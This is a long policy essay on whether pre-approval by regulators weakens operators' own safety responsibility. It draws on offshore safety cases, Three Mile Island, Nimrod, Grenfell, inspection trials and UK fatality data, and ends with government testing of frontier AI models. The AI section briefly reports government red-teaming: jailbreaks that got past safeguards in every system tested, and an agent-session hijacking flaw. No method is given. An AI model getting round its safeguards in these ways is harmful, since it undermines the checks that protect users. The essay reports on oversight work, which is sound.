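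Pape states explicitly that acceptance does not reduce the operator's responsibility. This makes practical sense because HSE cannot always be on the platform and depends on the operator for much of what it knows. If acceptance moved the blame to HSE, an operator would also have a motive to hide its doubts until HSE had granted it.

The law cannot stop a manager from feeling that HSE has approved his platform and he can relax. The 1979 advisory committee feared this when it argued against interventionist licensing. Cullen knew about that argument but still recommended formal acceptance because of the particular dangers offshore, where people live next to the oil and gas and cannot escape on foot.

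There is some evidence that having to satisfy HSE made operators try harder. Wilkinson describes a company that rethought its living quarters when it learned that the new regulations were coming, and built new ones on a separate structure 70 metres from the rest of the complex. Another company discovered while preparing its case that long stretches of pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. He thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. A regulator chose these examples, so they show that a prior check can increase a firm's own effort, but not how often it does.

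In the first round, companies submitted all but one of 215 safety cases on time, and the exception was a day late, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. But Woolfson, an academic critic of the industry, cited reports that 11 important safety valves had not worked properly during a shutdown of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. In the Commons debate of March 1991, Labour MPs said contract workers were afraid to ask about safety in case somebody wrote "not required back" on their files. A safety case is much less useful if the people who know its faults are afraid to mention them.

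Britain has not had another platform disaster like Piper Alpha, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. If such disasters happened once every 25 years on average under the old system, there would be about a one in five chance of going 38 years without one even if nothing had improved.

### Three Mile Island

American nuclear power stations were under much closer state control than Piper Alpha. A company needed a federal permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, and control room operators needed licences too. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and the reactor was badly damaged.

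President Carter asked the mathematician John Kemeny to chair a commission of inquiry, which reported that October. It found a problem very like the one in paragraph 28 of the Robens Report. The regulations had become so large and complex that companies and officials spent immense effort on compliance, and "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety". The commission thought that regulations on this scale could make nuclear power less safe, and that the industry needed "an absorbing concern with safety".

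This is probably the best support for the Robens committee from any later inquiry, though the two problems were not identical. The committee described apathy, whereas the nuclear companies worked hard to satisfy the regulator, and this took attention away from dangers that the rules did not emphasise. Licensing had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks, but the accident began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had recognised the danger, but their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

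The Kemeny Commission also blamed the industry's good safety record. After years without apparent harm to any member of the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction. This attitude could have developed without any regulation. The Robens committee similarly attributed apathy to the rarity of serious accidents.

The commission wanted the companies to be responsible for safety in all circumstances, including during an accident, and to set and police their own standards of excellence. It still wanted the state to regulate them, and it called for a reorganised regulator, tougher inspection and better training for operators. Later that year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to review its members' plants, and federal licensing continued.

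### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases were supposed to stop people from confusing compliance with safety, but they can become an exercise in compliance. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

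The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but it gave the ministry the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

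Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They were writing the safety case to document a conclusion they had already reached, so he called it a paperwork exercise. A long safety record had made them less curious, as one had in the American nuclear industry.

The arrangements also differed from those offshore in ways that made this failure more likely. The organisation that flew the aircraft had not done the analysis itself, and it did not have to convince a separate regulator, because the ministry was responsible for approving its own aircraft. Each organisation could assume that another had done the serious checking.

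Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written mainly by the people who used the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also recommended an independent military airworthiness authority, which the ministry established in 2010.

### Grenfell Tower and the approval of tall buildings

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread rapidly up the outside of the building through cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment. The cladding panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

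English building regulations had relied largely on goals since the 1980s. They required a building's outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and government guidance suggested ways to do this. At Grenfell Tower, the council's building control department was also supposed to check the work, and it issued a completion certificate in July 2016. Neither the goal-setting duty nor the official check prevented the cladding from being installed.

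The public inquiry's final report, which its chairman Sir Martin Moore-Bick published in September 2024, explains how this happened. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each assumed that somebody else was responsible for the fire safety of the outer wall. Building control failed to establish whether the design complied with the regulations. Many people in the industry assumed that following the government's guidance was enough, although the guidance was unclear and officials had ignored warnings about it.

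Grenfell is strong evidence that setting goals does not by itself make people take responsibility. On the Robens committee's theory, firms with fewer detailed instructions should have thought harder about the danger, but the broad duty let several firms at Grenfell leave the thinking to one another. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had deliberately misled customers about how their products behaved in fires. Neither a change of attitude towards the law nor a general duty would necessarily have prevented that dishonesty.

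Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, had reviewed the whole system in *Building a Safer Future* (2018). She blamed ignorance, indifference, unclear responsibilities and weak enforcement. Her remedy was close to Cullen's for oil platforms. Named people would be responsible at each stage of a tall building's life and would have to satisfy a regulator before going on to the next. She opposed a return to detailed rules, partly because she thought they would stop builders from taking responsibility for their own decisions.

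Ministers accepted most of Hackitt's plan, but in December 2018 they also banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats at least 18 metres high. This prescriptive rule was sensible by the Robens committee's own test, because the danger and the solution were clear enough that builders did not need a sophisticated safety argument to recognise them.

The Building Safety Act 2022 and its regulations put the rest of the plan into law. They give separate duties to the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor. For blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, a new Building Safety Regulator has to approve the design before construction and certify the finished building before residents move in. Once people live there, a named owner or manager has to assess the risks of fire and structural failure and write a safety case report.

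The regulator was supposed to decide applications for new blocks within 12 weeks, but by 2025 many developers were waiting far longer. The regulator complained that many applications did not explain how the building would comply. Some developers may have been used to leaving gaps for building control to find, though others blamed unclear guidance and a shortage of qualified staff.

Moore-Bick's inquiry went further, recommending that principal contractors need a licence to work on these buildings, and that one of their directors or senior managers personally undertake, in each application for approval, to take all reasonable care over the building's safety. This would partly answer the Robens committee's worry about licences, since a manager would have to accept responsibility in writing before the authorities gave permission.

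### When a prior check weakens the operator's responsibility

In all these cases, the law made the operator or builder responsible for safety before the disaster. Repeating this in a licence or a letter of acceptance would have achieved little. A check is more likely to strengthen a firm's own effort if the firm has to find the dangers itself and defend its reasoning to someone who understands the subject and can refuse approval. The Nimrod case shows the risk of having a contractor do the thinking and the customer approve the result.

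Regulators also have to keep checking a site after they have allowed it to operate. Piper Alpha had a permit-to-work system on paper, but a regulator would have learned little from only reading about it. To learn whether it worked, someone had to ask the night shift how they knew which pumps were out of service.

People did sometimes rely too much on others, but at Grenfell and in the Nimrod programme they relied at least as much on other companies as on the state, so removing the official check would not have solved the problem. Cullen, Kemeny, Haddon-Cave and Hackitt all wanted stronger outside scrutiny and clearer responsibility among the people running the risk, and none of them thought that strengthening one had to weaken the other.

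But inquiries are set up only after failures, so we cannot use these reports to work out how often a prior check led managers to fix a dangerous fault, or how often it encouraged them to stop looking for one.

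## What studies since 1974 show about inspection and firms' own safety effort

Studies of ordinary workplaces give a better idea of what usually follows an inspection, because they include the visits after which nothing went badly wrong. Researchers compare workplaces that inspectors visited with similar ones they did not visit. If inspections reduced firms' own safety effort enough to matter, the inspected workplaces should have at least as many injuries as the others.

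The comparison shows only the net effect. Suppose a visit leads a factory to fix faults that would have caused 15 per cent of its injuries, but the managers then relax, which adds back 6 per cent. Injuries still fall by 9 per cent. A fall in injuries therefore shows that visits do more good than harm, but some managers may still have relaxed.

It is also hard to find a fair comparison, because inspectors don't normally choose workplaces at random. They often pick dangerous ones, which would have more injuries than average whatever the inspector did, so inspection looks harmful. They also visit after accidents, and a factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, so inspection looks useful. Choosing which workplaces to inspect at random removes both problems.

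### Random inspections in the United States

California's safety agency chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not choose. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on employment or wages and no damage to sales or credit ratings.

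The team counted injuries from workers' insurance claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. A visit can prompt a firm to record injuries it used to ignore, which would make its log look worse even if the workplace had become safer.

The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), ran a much larger lottery. Each year it randomly chose which workplaces to inspect from those with injury rates two to four times the national average. A study by the same team as the California one covered 13,251 of these workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries, meaning those that kept somebody off work, by 3 per cent over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, slightly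 above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

That 3 per cent is an average over all the chosen workplaces, including the fifth that OSHA never inspected. Dividing it by the 80 per cent that OSHA inspected gives a fall of about 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 to prevent each serious injury, not counting what the firms spent on improvements.

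The published paper gives a larger effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Both sets of figures imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace, so a more dangerous sample does not explain the difference. But within three years OSHA inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, so a simple comparison understates the effect of inspection. The researchers also made estimates that correct for this, and the correction probably explains much of the difference.

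Either way, the inspected workplaces did not get worse. The trial also gives some support to the Robens committee's view that inspectors should concentrate on the worst problems. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit was likely to do the most good.

The newest review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), found a larger average effect. It combined 12 studies and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a plausible range from 3 to 43 per cent. But the results varied so much between studies that the average is not very informative, and most of the studies were not randomised. The two studies that the team added to an earlier review, one of which was the federal trial, showed a reduction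 of 11 per cent. A fall of about a tenth is probably a better guess for a typical inspection than a fall of a quarter.

### Penalties and publicity

Firms may respond more to the penalty that follows an inspection than to the inspection itself. For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 publications and kept 43 studies. They found strong evidence that inspections leading to a citation or penalty reduced injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties had no effect. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) also reports that the chance of an inspection had less effect than an actual penalty.

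This challenges the Robens committee's view that skilled advice should come first, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because inspectors penalise firms where they find something wrong, and those firms have more room to improve. A well-run factory that passes its inspection may have few injuries left to prevent. An earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke and colleagues, 2013), reached much more cautious conclusions. It found that inspections reduced injuries in the long term but not the short term, that the effect of fines was uncertain, and that the evidence was of low or very low quality.

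In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces that had broken safety law, generally when the fine was above a certain amount. Firms fined just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be very similar, but generally only those above it get the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study how other workplaces reacted to the publicity. After a press release, they complied much better with the law and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

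These other workplaces matter because the committee's theory was about firms in general, not only those that inspectors visited. Johnson's study shows that uninspected firms put more effort into safety after learning that the state had punished another firm. However, he thinks employers mainly wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, so they may have become more careful without feeling more responsible.

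### Whether managers make more effort themselves

Injuries are an indirect measure of effort, because a firm can reduce them by fitting the guard an inspector demanded while its directors ignore everything else. One way to check for wider effort is to look at injuries that the rules do not address. A 2005 study by John Mendeloff and Wayne Gray, which Schubert and colleagues include, separated injuries related to OSHA's standards from other injuries. Both kinds fell after inspections with penalties, which suggests that managers did more than correct the listed faults. The committee had feared that people who thought in terms of rules would neglect the dangers that no rule covered.

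In a Norwegian trial, the labour inspectorate randomly assigned municipal home-care services to receive an inspection, a half-day workshop with inspectors, or neither. The visits dealt with problems such as heavy lifting and stress, and inspectors found breaches of the law in 28 of the 29 municipalities they inspected. Three months later, Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues began asking the managers what they had done about these problems (*Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, 2022).

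| What managers reported | Inspection | Workshop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or planned measures to improve working conditions | 97% | 78% | 81% |
| Of these managers, those identifying hazards and assessing risks | 77% | 68% | 48% |
| Of these managers, those planning a systematic approach to safety | 37% | 39% | 33% |

The inspected managers were more likely than the uninspected ones to report new measures and to say they were looking for hazards themselves, so inspection clearly did not make them passive. Inspectors could follow up a visit with formal orders, but the workshops offered only guidance. The workshops had no clear effect, although the people who attended found them about as useful as others found the inspections. This again suggests that friendly advice may do less than the committee hoped.

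But orders also make the result harder to interpret, because some managers may have done only what the inspector told them. Inspection made no clear difference to plans for a systematic approach, which would be better evidence of lasting commitment. The survey covered only 124 managers, who may have wanted to give a good impression. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same trial, found no significant effect on workers' sick leave or on how healthy they said they were. Many workers had dropped out of the study by then, and the pandemic had disrupted their work.

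Other research supports the committee's argument somewhat better. If an inspection changed how directors thought about safety, their other sites should improve too. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which inspections at one site did not necessarily make a company's other sites safer. In another study, companies caught breaking the law in one state committed fewer violations there afterwards but more in other states. These companies seem to have moved their effort to wherever they thought regulators were watching. That is different from believing that safety is the state's job, but it falls well short of the self-generating effort the committee wanted.

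The review also mentions a study in which repeated violations became less common after inspections at companies with 250 or more employees, but more common at companies with up to 20. Small employers may come to depend on the inspector, but they are also less likely to have anyone who can prevent a problem from returning, and an inspector who has found a fault once may look harder for it next time.

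Psychologists and economists have found that outside sanctions sometimes displace people's own motives. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. When six of them introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, until the fine let them pay for the extra time. In a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), people did less for a partner on average when the partner forced them to do a minimum amount, which is closer to a prescriptive rule than a fine is. These results make the committee's theory believable, but they concern individuals deciding how to treat somebody else in a simple situation. Safety in a firm depends on budgets,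 equipment and many people who never meet an inspector. The Haifa fine was also very small. British employers may well have treated the average fine of £40 in 1970 as a price too, but that would be at least as much a reason to increase fines as to have fewer rules.

None of these studies compares a country that has detailed rules with one that has general duties. The American trials varied which firms were inspected, but all the firms were under the same law, much of which consisted of prescriptive rules. The trials are good evidence against the idea that an inspection makes a firm careless, but they don't show whether American managers would think harder about safety under an Act like Britain's.

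### British deaths since 1974

Britain did change its style of law, so its accident record might seem to test Robens's argument. Deaths at work have fallen a long way. Statista's *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023), which reproduces HSE's yearly series, gives 651 deaths for 1974. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) counts 126 workers killed in accidents in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. That is the lowest number of deaths on record outside the pandemic years.

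HSM's *British workplaces among safest in the world* reported that, on the Act's fortieth anniversary, HSE said an 85 per cent fall in workplace deaths illustrated the law's enormous impact. The accompanying totals, over 650 deaths in 1974 and 133 forty years later, give a fall of about 80 per cent. The percentages probably differ because the later total includes self-employed people, while the 1974 total covers only employees.

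Changes in what officials count affect other comparisons too. The yearly total of deaths rose from 440 in 1980 to 495 in 1981, when the figures began to include the self-employed. It jumped again in 1988/89, to 609, because of the Piper Alpha disaster. The Robens committee counted 985 deaths in 1970, but its total included ships' crews, whom HSE's modern figures leave out. Anyone who compared that total with the 651 deaths of 1974 might conclude that deaths had fallen by a third before the Act had time to take effect.

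Alan Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, has made the most careful attempt to separate the possible causes. In *What difference did Robens make?* (2022), he adjusted the figures for changes in coverage and the size of the workforce, and found that the rate of fatal injury fell by 88 per cent between 1974 and 2019/20, an average of 4.8 per cent a year. But deaths had already been falling by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1970, under the law that the committee criticised.

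If the death rate had kept falling at 3.5 per cent a year for the next 45 years, it would have been about 80 per cent lower by 2019/20. The actual fall was 88 per cent, so most of the improvement would have happened if the old trend had continued. The difference is still important, because the final death rate was about 40 per cent lower than the old trend would have made it. However, there is no way to know whether that trend would have continued, and comparing two periods cannot show what made the second one better.

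Other countries provide another comparison. Spence calculated how quickly fatal injury rates fell in seven other large industrial countries with reasonably consistent figures.

| Country | Period | Average yearly fall in the fatal injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1974 to 2019/20 | 4.8% |
| Poland | 1975 to 2015 | 4.7% |
| Canada | 1985 to 2018 | 4.6% |
| Spain | 1980 to 2019 | 4.5% |
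| France | 1974 to 2015 | 4.4% |
| Japan | 1979 to 2020 | 4.2% |
| Germany | 1990 to 2015 | 7.2% |
| United States | 1992 to 2018 | 1.1% |

Britain did about as well as most of these countries. Poland improved almost as fast, although it spent the first 14 of those years under a communist government. These results are hard to explain if the 1974 Act was the main reason for Britain's progress. But some of the other countries also moved towards general duties. The European directive of 1989, which made risk assessment compulsory in Britain, applied to France, Spain and Germany too. Their progress may therefore be partly due to laws like Britain's. Spence did not examine the details of each system.

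Britain's rate of fatal injury was also about half the EU average in 2018, after adjusting for each country's mix of industries, though it was slightly above Germany's. This isn't strong evidence for the Act either, because Britain already compared well with most industrial countries when the Robens committee sat.

### The move away from dangerous work

Much of the fall in injuries came from changes in the work people did. Suppose half of a country's workers do dangerous jobs, with 10 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and the other half do safer jobs, with 2. The average is 6. If the share in dangerous jobs drops to a fifth, the average falls by 40 per cent, to 3.6, even though neither kind of job has become safer.

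Something like this happened in Britain. In Spence's figures, manufacturing's share of employment fell from 26.9 per cent in 1974 to 7.6 per cent, while services grew from 60.8 to 83.6 per cent. In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in mines and quarries alone, roughly the number who died each year in all British workplaces in the late 2010s.

Davies and Jones (2005), in *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, estimated how much this shift affected non-fatal injuries. The injury rates they studied fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Changes in people's occupations alone would have reduced the rates by about 20 per cent, some 60 per cent of the actual fall. After also accounting for hours, time in the job and other characteristics, they found no industry whose injury rate had fallen further than these factors predicted.

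The economy can also affect safety without any change in the law. Davies and Jones found that major injuries were 11 to 12 per cent more common in a boom than in a recession. Firms take on more new workers in a boom, and people are at greatest risk in their first four months in a job. They therefore doubted that national injury rates were a fair measure of how well regulators were doing.

Spence extended this work and found that British industry had changed at about the same pace in the rest of the period. Several other large economies had also shifted towards services, to a similar degree, so the shift could not explain why Britain did better than some of them on non-fatal injuries. He concluded that the system created after the Robens Report was partly responsible for the improvement in safety, especially the fall in non-fatal injuries.

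This judgment is reasonable, but the non-fatal figures are less convincing than they look. Spence contrasts a fall of 4 per cent a year after 1986 with a rise of 1.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, but part of that rise came from better reporting. The later figures also start 12 years after the Act, so they leave out the period when any change in employers' attitudes should have been easiest to see.

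Accident figures also leave out most of the deaths that work causes. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work leads to around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. Many of these people were exposed decades ago, so their deaths are weak evidence of how employers behave today. Spence found that self-reported stress, depression and anxiety caused by work more than doubled between 1990 and 2019/20, although people have also become more willing to report them. He did not think the evidence allowed an overall judgment of the Act's effect on health.

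### Whether self-regulation weakens when enforcement does

Even if the Act improved safety, it may have needed an active inspectorate to do so. In *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (1988), Sandra Dawson and colleagues studied how firms managed safety in chemicals, construction and retailing. They argued that self-regulation depended on support from outside the firm, including inspectors and well-organised workers. Both weakened in the early 1980s, when Britain was also in recession, and serious injury rates in manufacturing and construction rose. On this view, making firms legally responsible for safety is not enough to sustain their own efforts.

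Steve Tombs and David Whyte made a stronger version of this argument in *Regulatory Surrender* (2010). They calculated that HSE's inspections and investigations had each fallen by about two-thirds in roughly a decade, and its prosecutions by about half. They blamed a political consensus that most businesses wanted to obey the law and needed only advice. In their view, firms complied because they feared being caught, so safety would eventually decline if the state stopped checking.

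In March 2011 the government cut inspection further, announcing that HSE would make a third fewer planned inspections and stop routine visits to many industries it considered less dangerous. By the early 2020s HSE was completing fewer than 300 prosecutions a year, so any one firm was very unlikely to be prosecuted. Fines, however, have become much heavier. Since 2016 courts have based them partly on a company's turnover, and the average fine in HSE's cases has generally been above £100,000.

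The death rate does not closely follow these changes in enforcement. It kept falling through the 2000s, while inspections were dropping sharply. According to Spence, the fall largely stopped around 2009/10, shortly before the government's cuts. HSE now thinks the rate is still falling, but more slowly. The critics can reply that bad habits take years to develop and that an accident may happen long after a firm has stopped maintaining its equipment. That could be true, but with a delay of unknown length, almost any pattern would fit the theory.

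State inspections in Germany have fallen sharply, but a second group of inspectors, who work for the accident insurance institutions, also visits firms. Schubert and colleagues report that the state inspectorates made 624,014 visits to companies in 1991 and only 133,564 in 2023, a fall of almost 80 per cent. The insurance inspectors still made over 500,000 visits in 2023. Germany's fatal injury rate fell faster than Britain's over much of this period, but Germany is not a clear counterexample because its firms were not left to regulate themselves.

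Britain's self-employed workers are closer to the Robens committee's ideal in one respect, since they can hardly leave their own safety to a manager. Yet their fatal injury rate is about three times that of employees, and HSE finds it generally higher even within the same industry. They may do the more dangerous jobs in each industry, and they are often under pressure to finish quickly, but having nobody else to rely on has evidently not been enough to make them safe.

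Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review for the government, which was mainly concerned with the cost of safety regulations to business, gave a very different account of what had gone wrong. According to the summary in History of OSH's *Government Reviews*, Löfstedt concluded that the problem lay less in the regulations than in how people interpreted and applied them. He said that regulators enforced the law inconsistently, and that third parties encouraged firms to produce unnecessary paperwork and do far more than the law required. Lord Young had complained the year before that unqualified consultants were trying to remove every risk from ordinary workplaces.

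Löfstedt's findings are stronger evidence against the claim that British law was too strict than against Tombs and Whyte's argument. Some firms can do too much under the same Act that others neglect. For example, an office may pay a consultant for a needless risk assessment of its kettle while a small builder sends men onto a roof without protection. The findings also cast doubt on the Robens committee's hope that general duties would make managers use their own judgment, since many seem to have paid somebody else to judge for them.

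The most critical recent assessment is *Work and Health: 50 Years of Regulatory Failure* (2022) by Phil James and David Walters, published by the Institute of Employment Rights. They argue that the British system has hardly changed since 1974 and still fails to meet workers' needs. Brodie (2025), reviewing the book in the *Industrial Law Journal*, finds their case convincing and quotes their view that the basic problem is the state's "unwillingness" to protect workers adequately, which has left regulators without the capacity to do so. This is nearly the opposite of the Robens committee's complaint that people expected too much from the state.

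James and Walters also judge the Act by a wider standard than the Robens committee did, because they consider how low pay and other working conditions affect health. In *This is how we can properly protect the health and safety of workers* (2017), written with Tombs and Whyte, they proposed measures to supplement inspection. Workers would regain the right to sue employers for breaching statutory duties, and employers would have new duties to help injured and sick employees return to work. An employer who had to pay more of the cost of injuries would have a reason to prevent them even without inspections.

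## What governments test in AI models and who stays responsible

Governments began testing advanced AI models only in 2023, and they deal with a handful of companies instead of hundreds of thousands of workplaces. A model is the trained software behind a product such as a chatbot. Companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A state body tests a developer's model, before or after release, for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The best-known testing bodies are in Britain and the United States, and both rely mainly on the developers' consent.

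### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the government's technology department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It started without any legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Developers voluntarily give it access, often before public release, and no law guarantees it a minimum time for testing. Developers sometimes supply a version with the safeguards removed, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

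The institute's staff test whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, break into computer networks, or carry out long tasks without human control. They also try to get round the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are instructions that trick it into answering requests it should refuse. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in a model with better safeguards that another developer released six months later.

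In its *Approach to Evaluations* (2024), the institute described itself as a "secondary check" and said that its tests were not comprehensive and did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It also said it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release their models.

In an early joint test, for example, the institute and its American counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published their report four weeks after the release. Their testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, as other researchers had done with other companies' models. The institutes called their findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. The arrangement did not require Anthropic to wait for the report or to fix the problems it described.

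### The American center

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In 2024 NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to tell the public about the tests. The agreements also did not give NIST a veto over a model's release.

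The testing can still be useful to a developer. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over the session and impersonate the user, in an attack that worked about half the time. Only OpenAI could fix the flaws, and it did so within one business day.

FedScoop described a more recent kind of test in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI worked with the center on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and tried them on about 30 models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers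 cannot train their models on them. One of its executives said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

Officials can learn something from these results about what models know and when they refuse to answer. The results do not measure how likely somebody is to use a model to make a weapon, which also depends on that person's skills and access to materials, and on the developer's other precautions. A good score on the safety questions is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is safe to release.

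The center is also very small. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired and lost a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also runs the center.

The center has also stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had ordered this. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that informal reporting could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money. Outsiders can no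 longer use the center's reports to see whether a developer acted on a bad result.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Two months later, President Trump signed an executive order on testing. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main technical decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. The director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of the bodies the order tells officials to consult.

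Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release can come later, so a developer might give a model to its partners in March and to the public in May. News reports often mistakenly described the period as 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offers a week still complies with the order. The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together.

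The order's tests decide whether a model is covered. The order sets no safety standard that a covered model must meet before release, and it does not say what happens if a model does badly. It states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought officials were imposing a licence anyway could not sue on the basis of that statement alone.

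A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not count as covered under the order's tests. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review could miss risks if developers declined to take part or the government had too little time.

Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August. The White House said then that the tests would measure hacking ability, but it did not immediately say what measures it would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Protect Democracy, a campaigning organisation, sued in September for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

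On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. So nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether the framework says a developer stays responsible for a model after officials have tested it.

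### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes Fable as the publicly accessible version of Mythos and the measure as a ban on foreigners using it. But Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because it had no quick way to separate its American users from the rest. The models returned on 1 July.

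On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

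### Whether the result is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the American system now amounts to licensing. He writes that the president has taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. No single step created a licence, but Conner says OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and understood that a request from the same government was hard to refuse. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), written while GPT-5.6 was still waiting.

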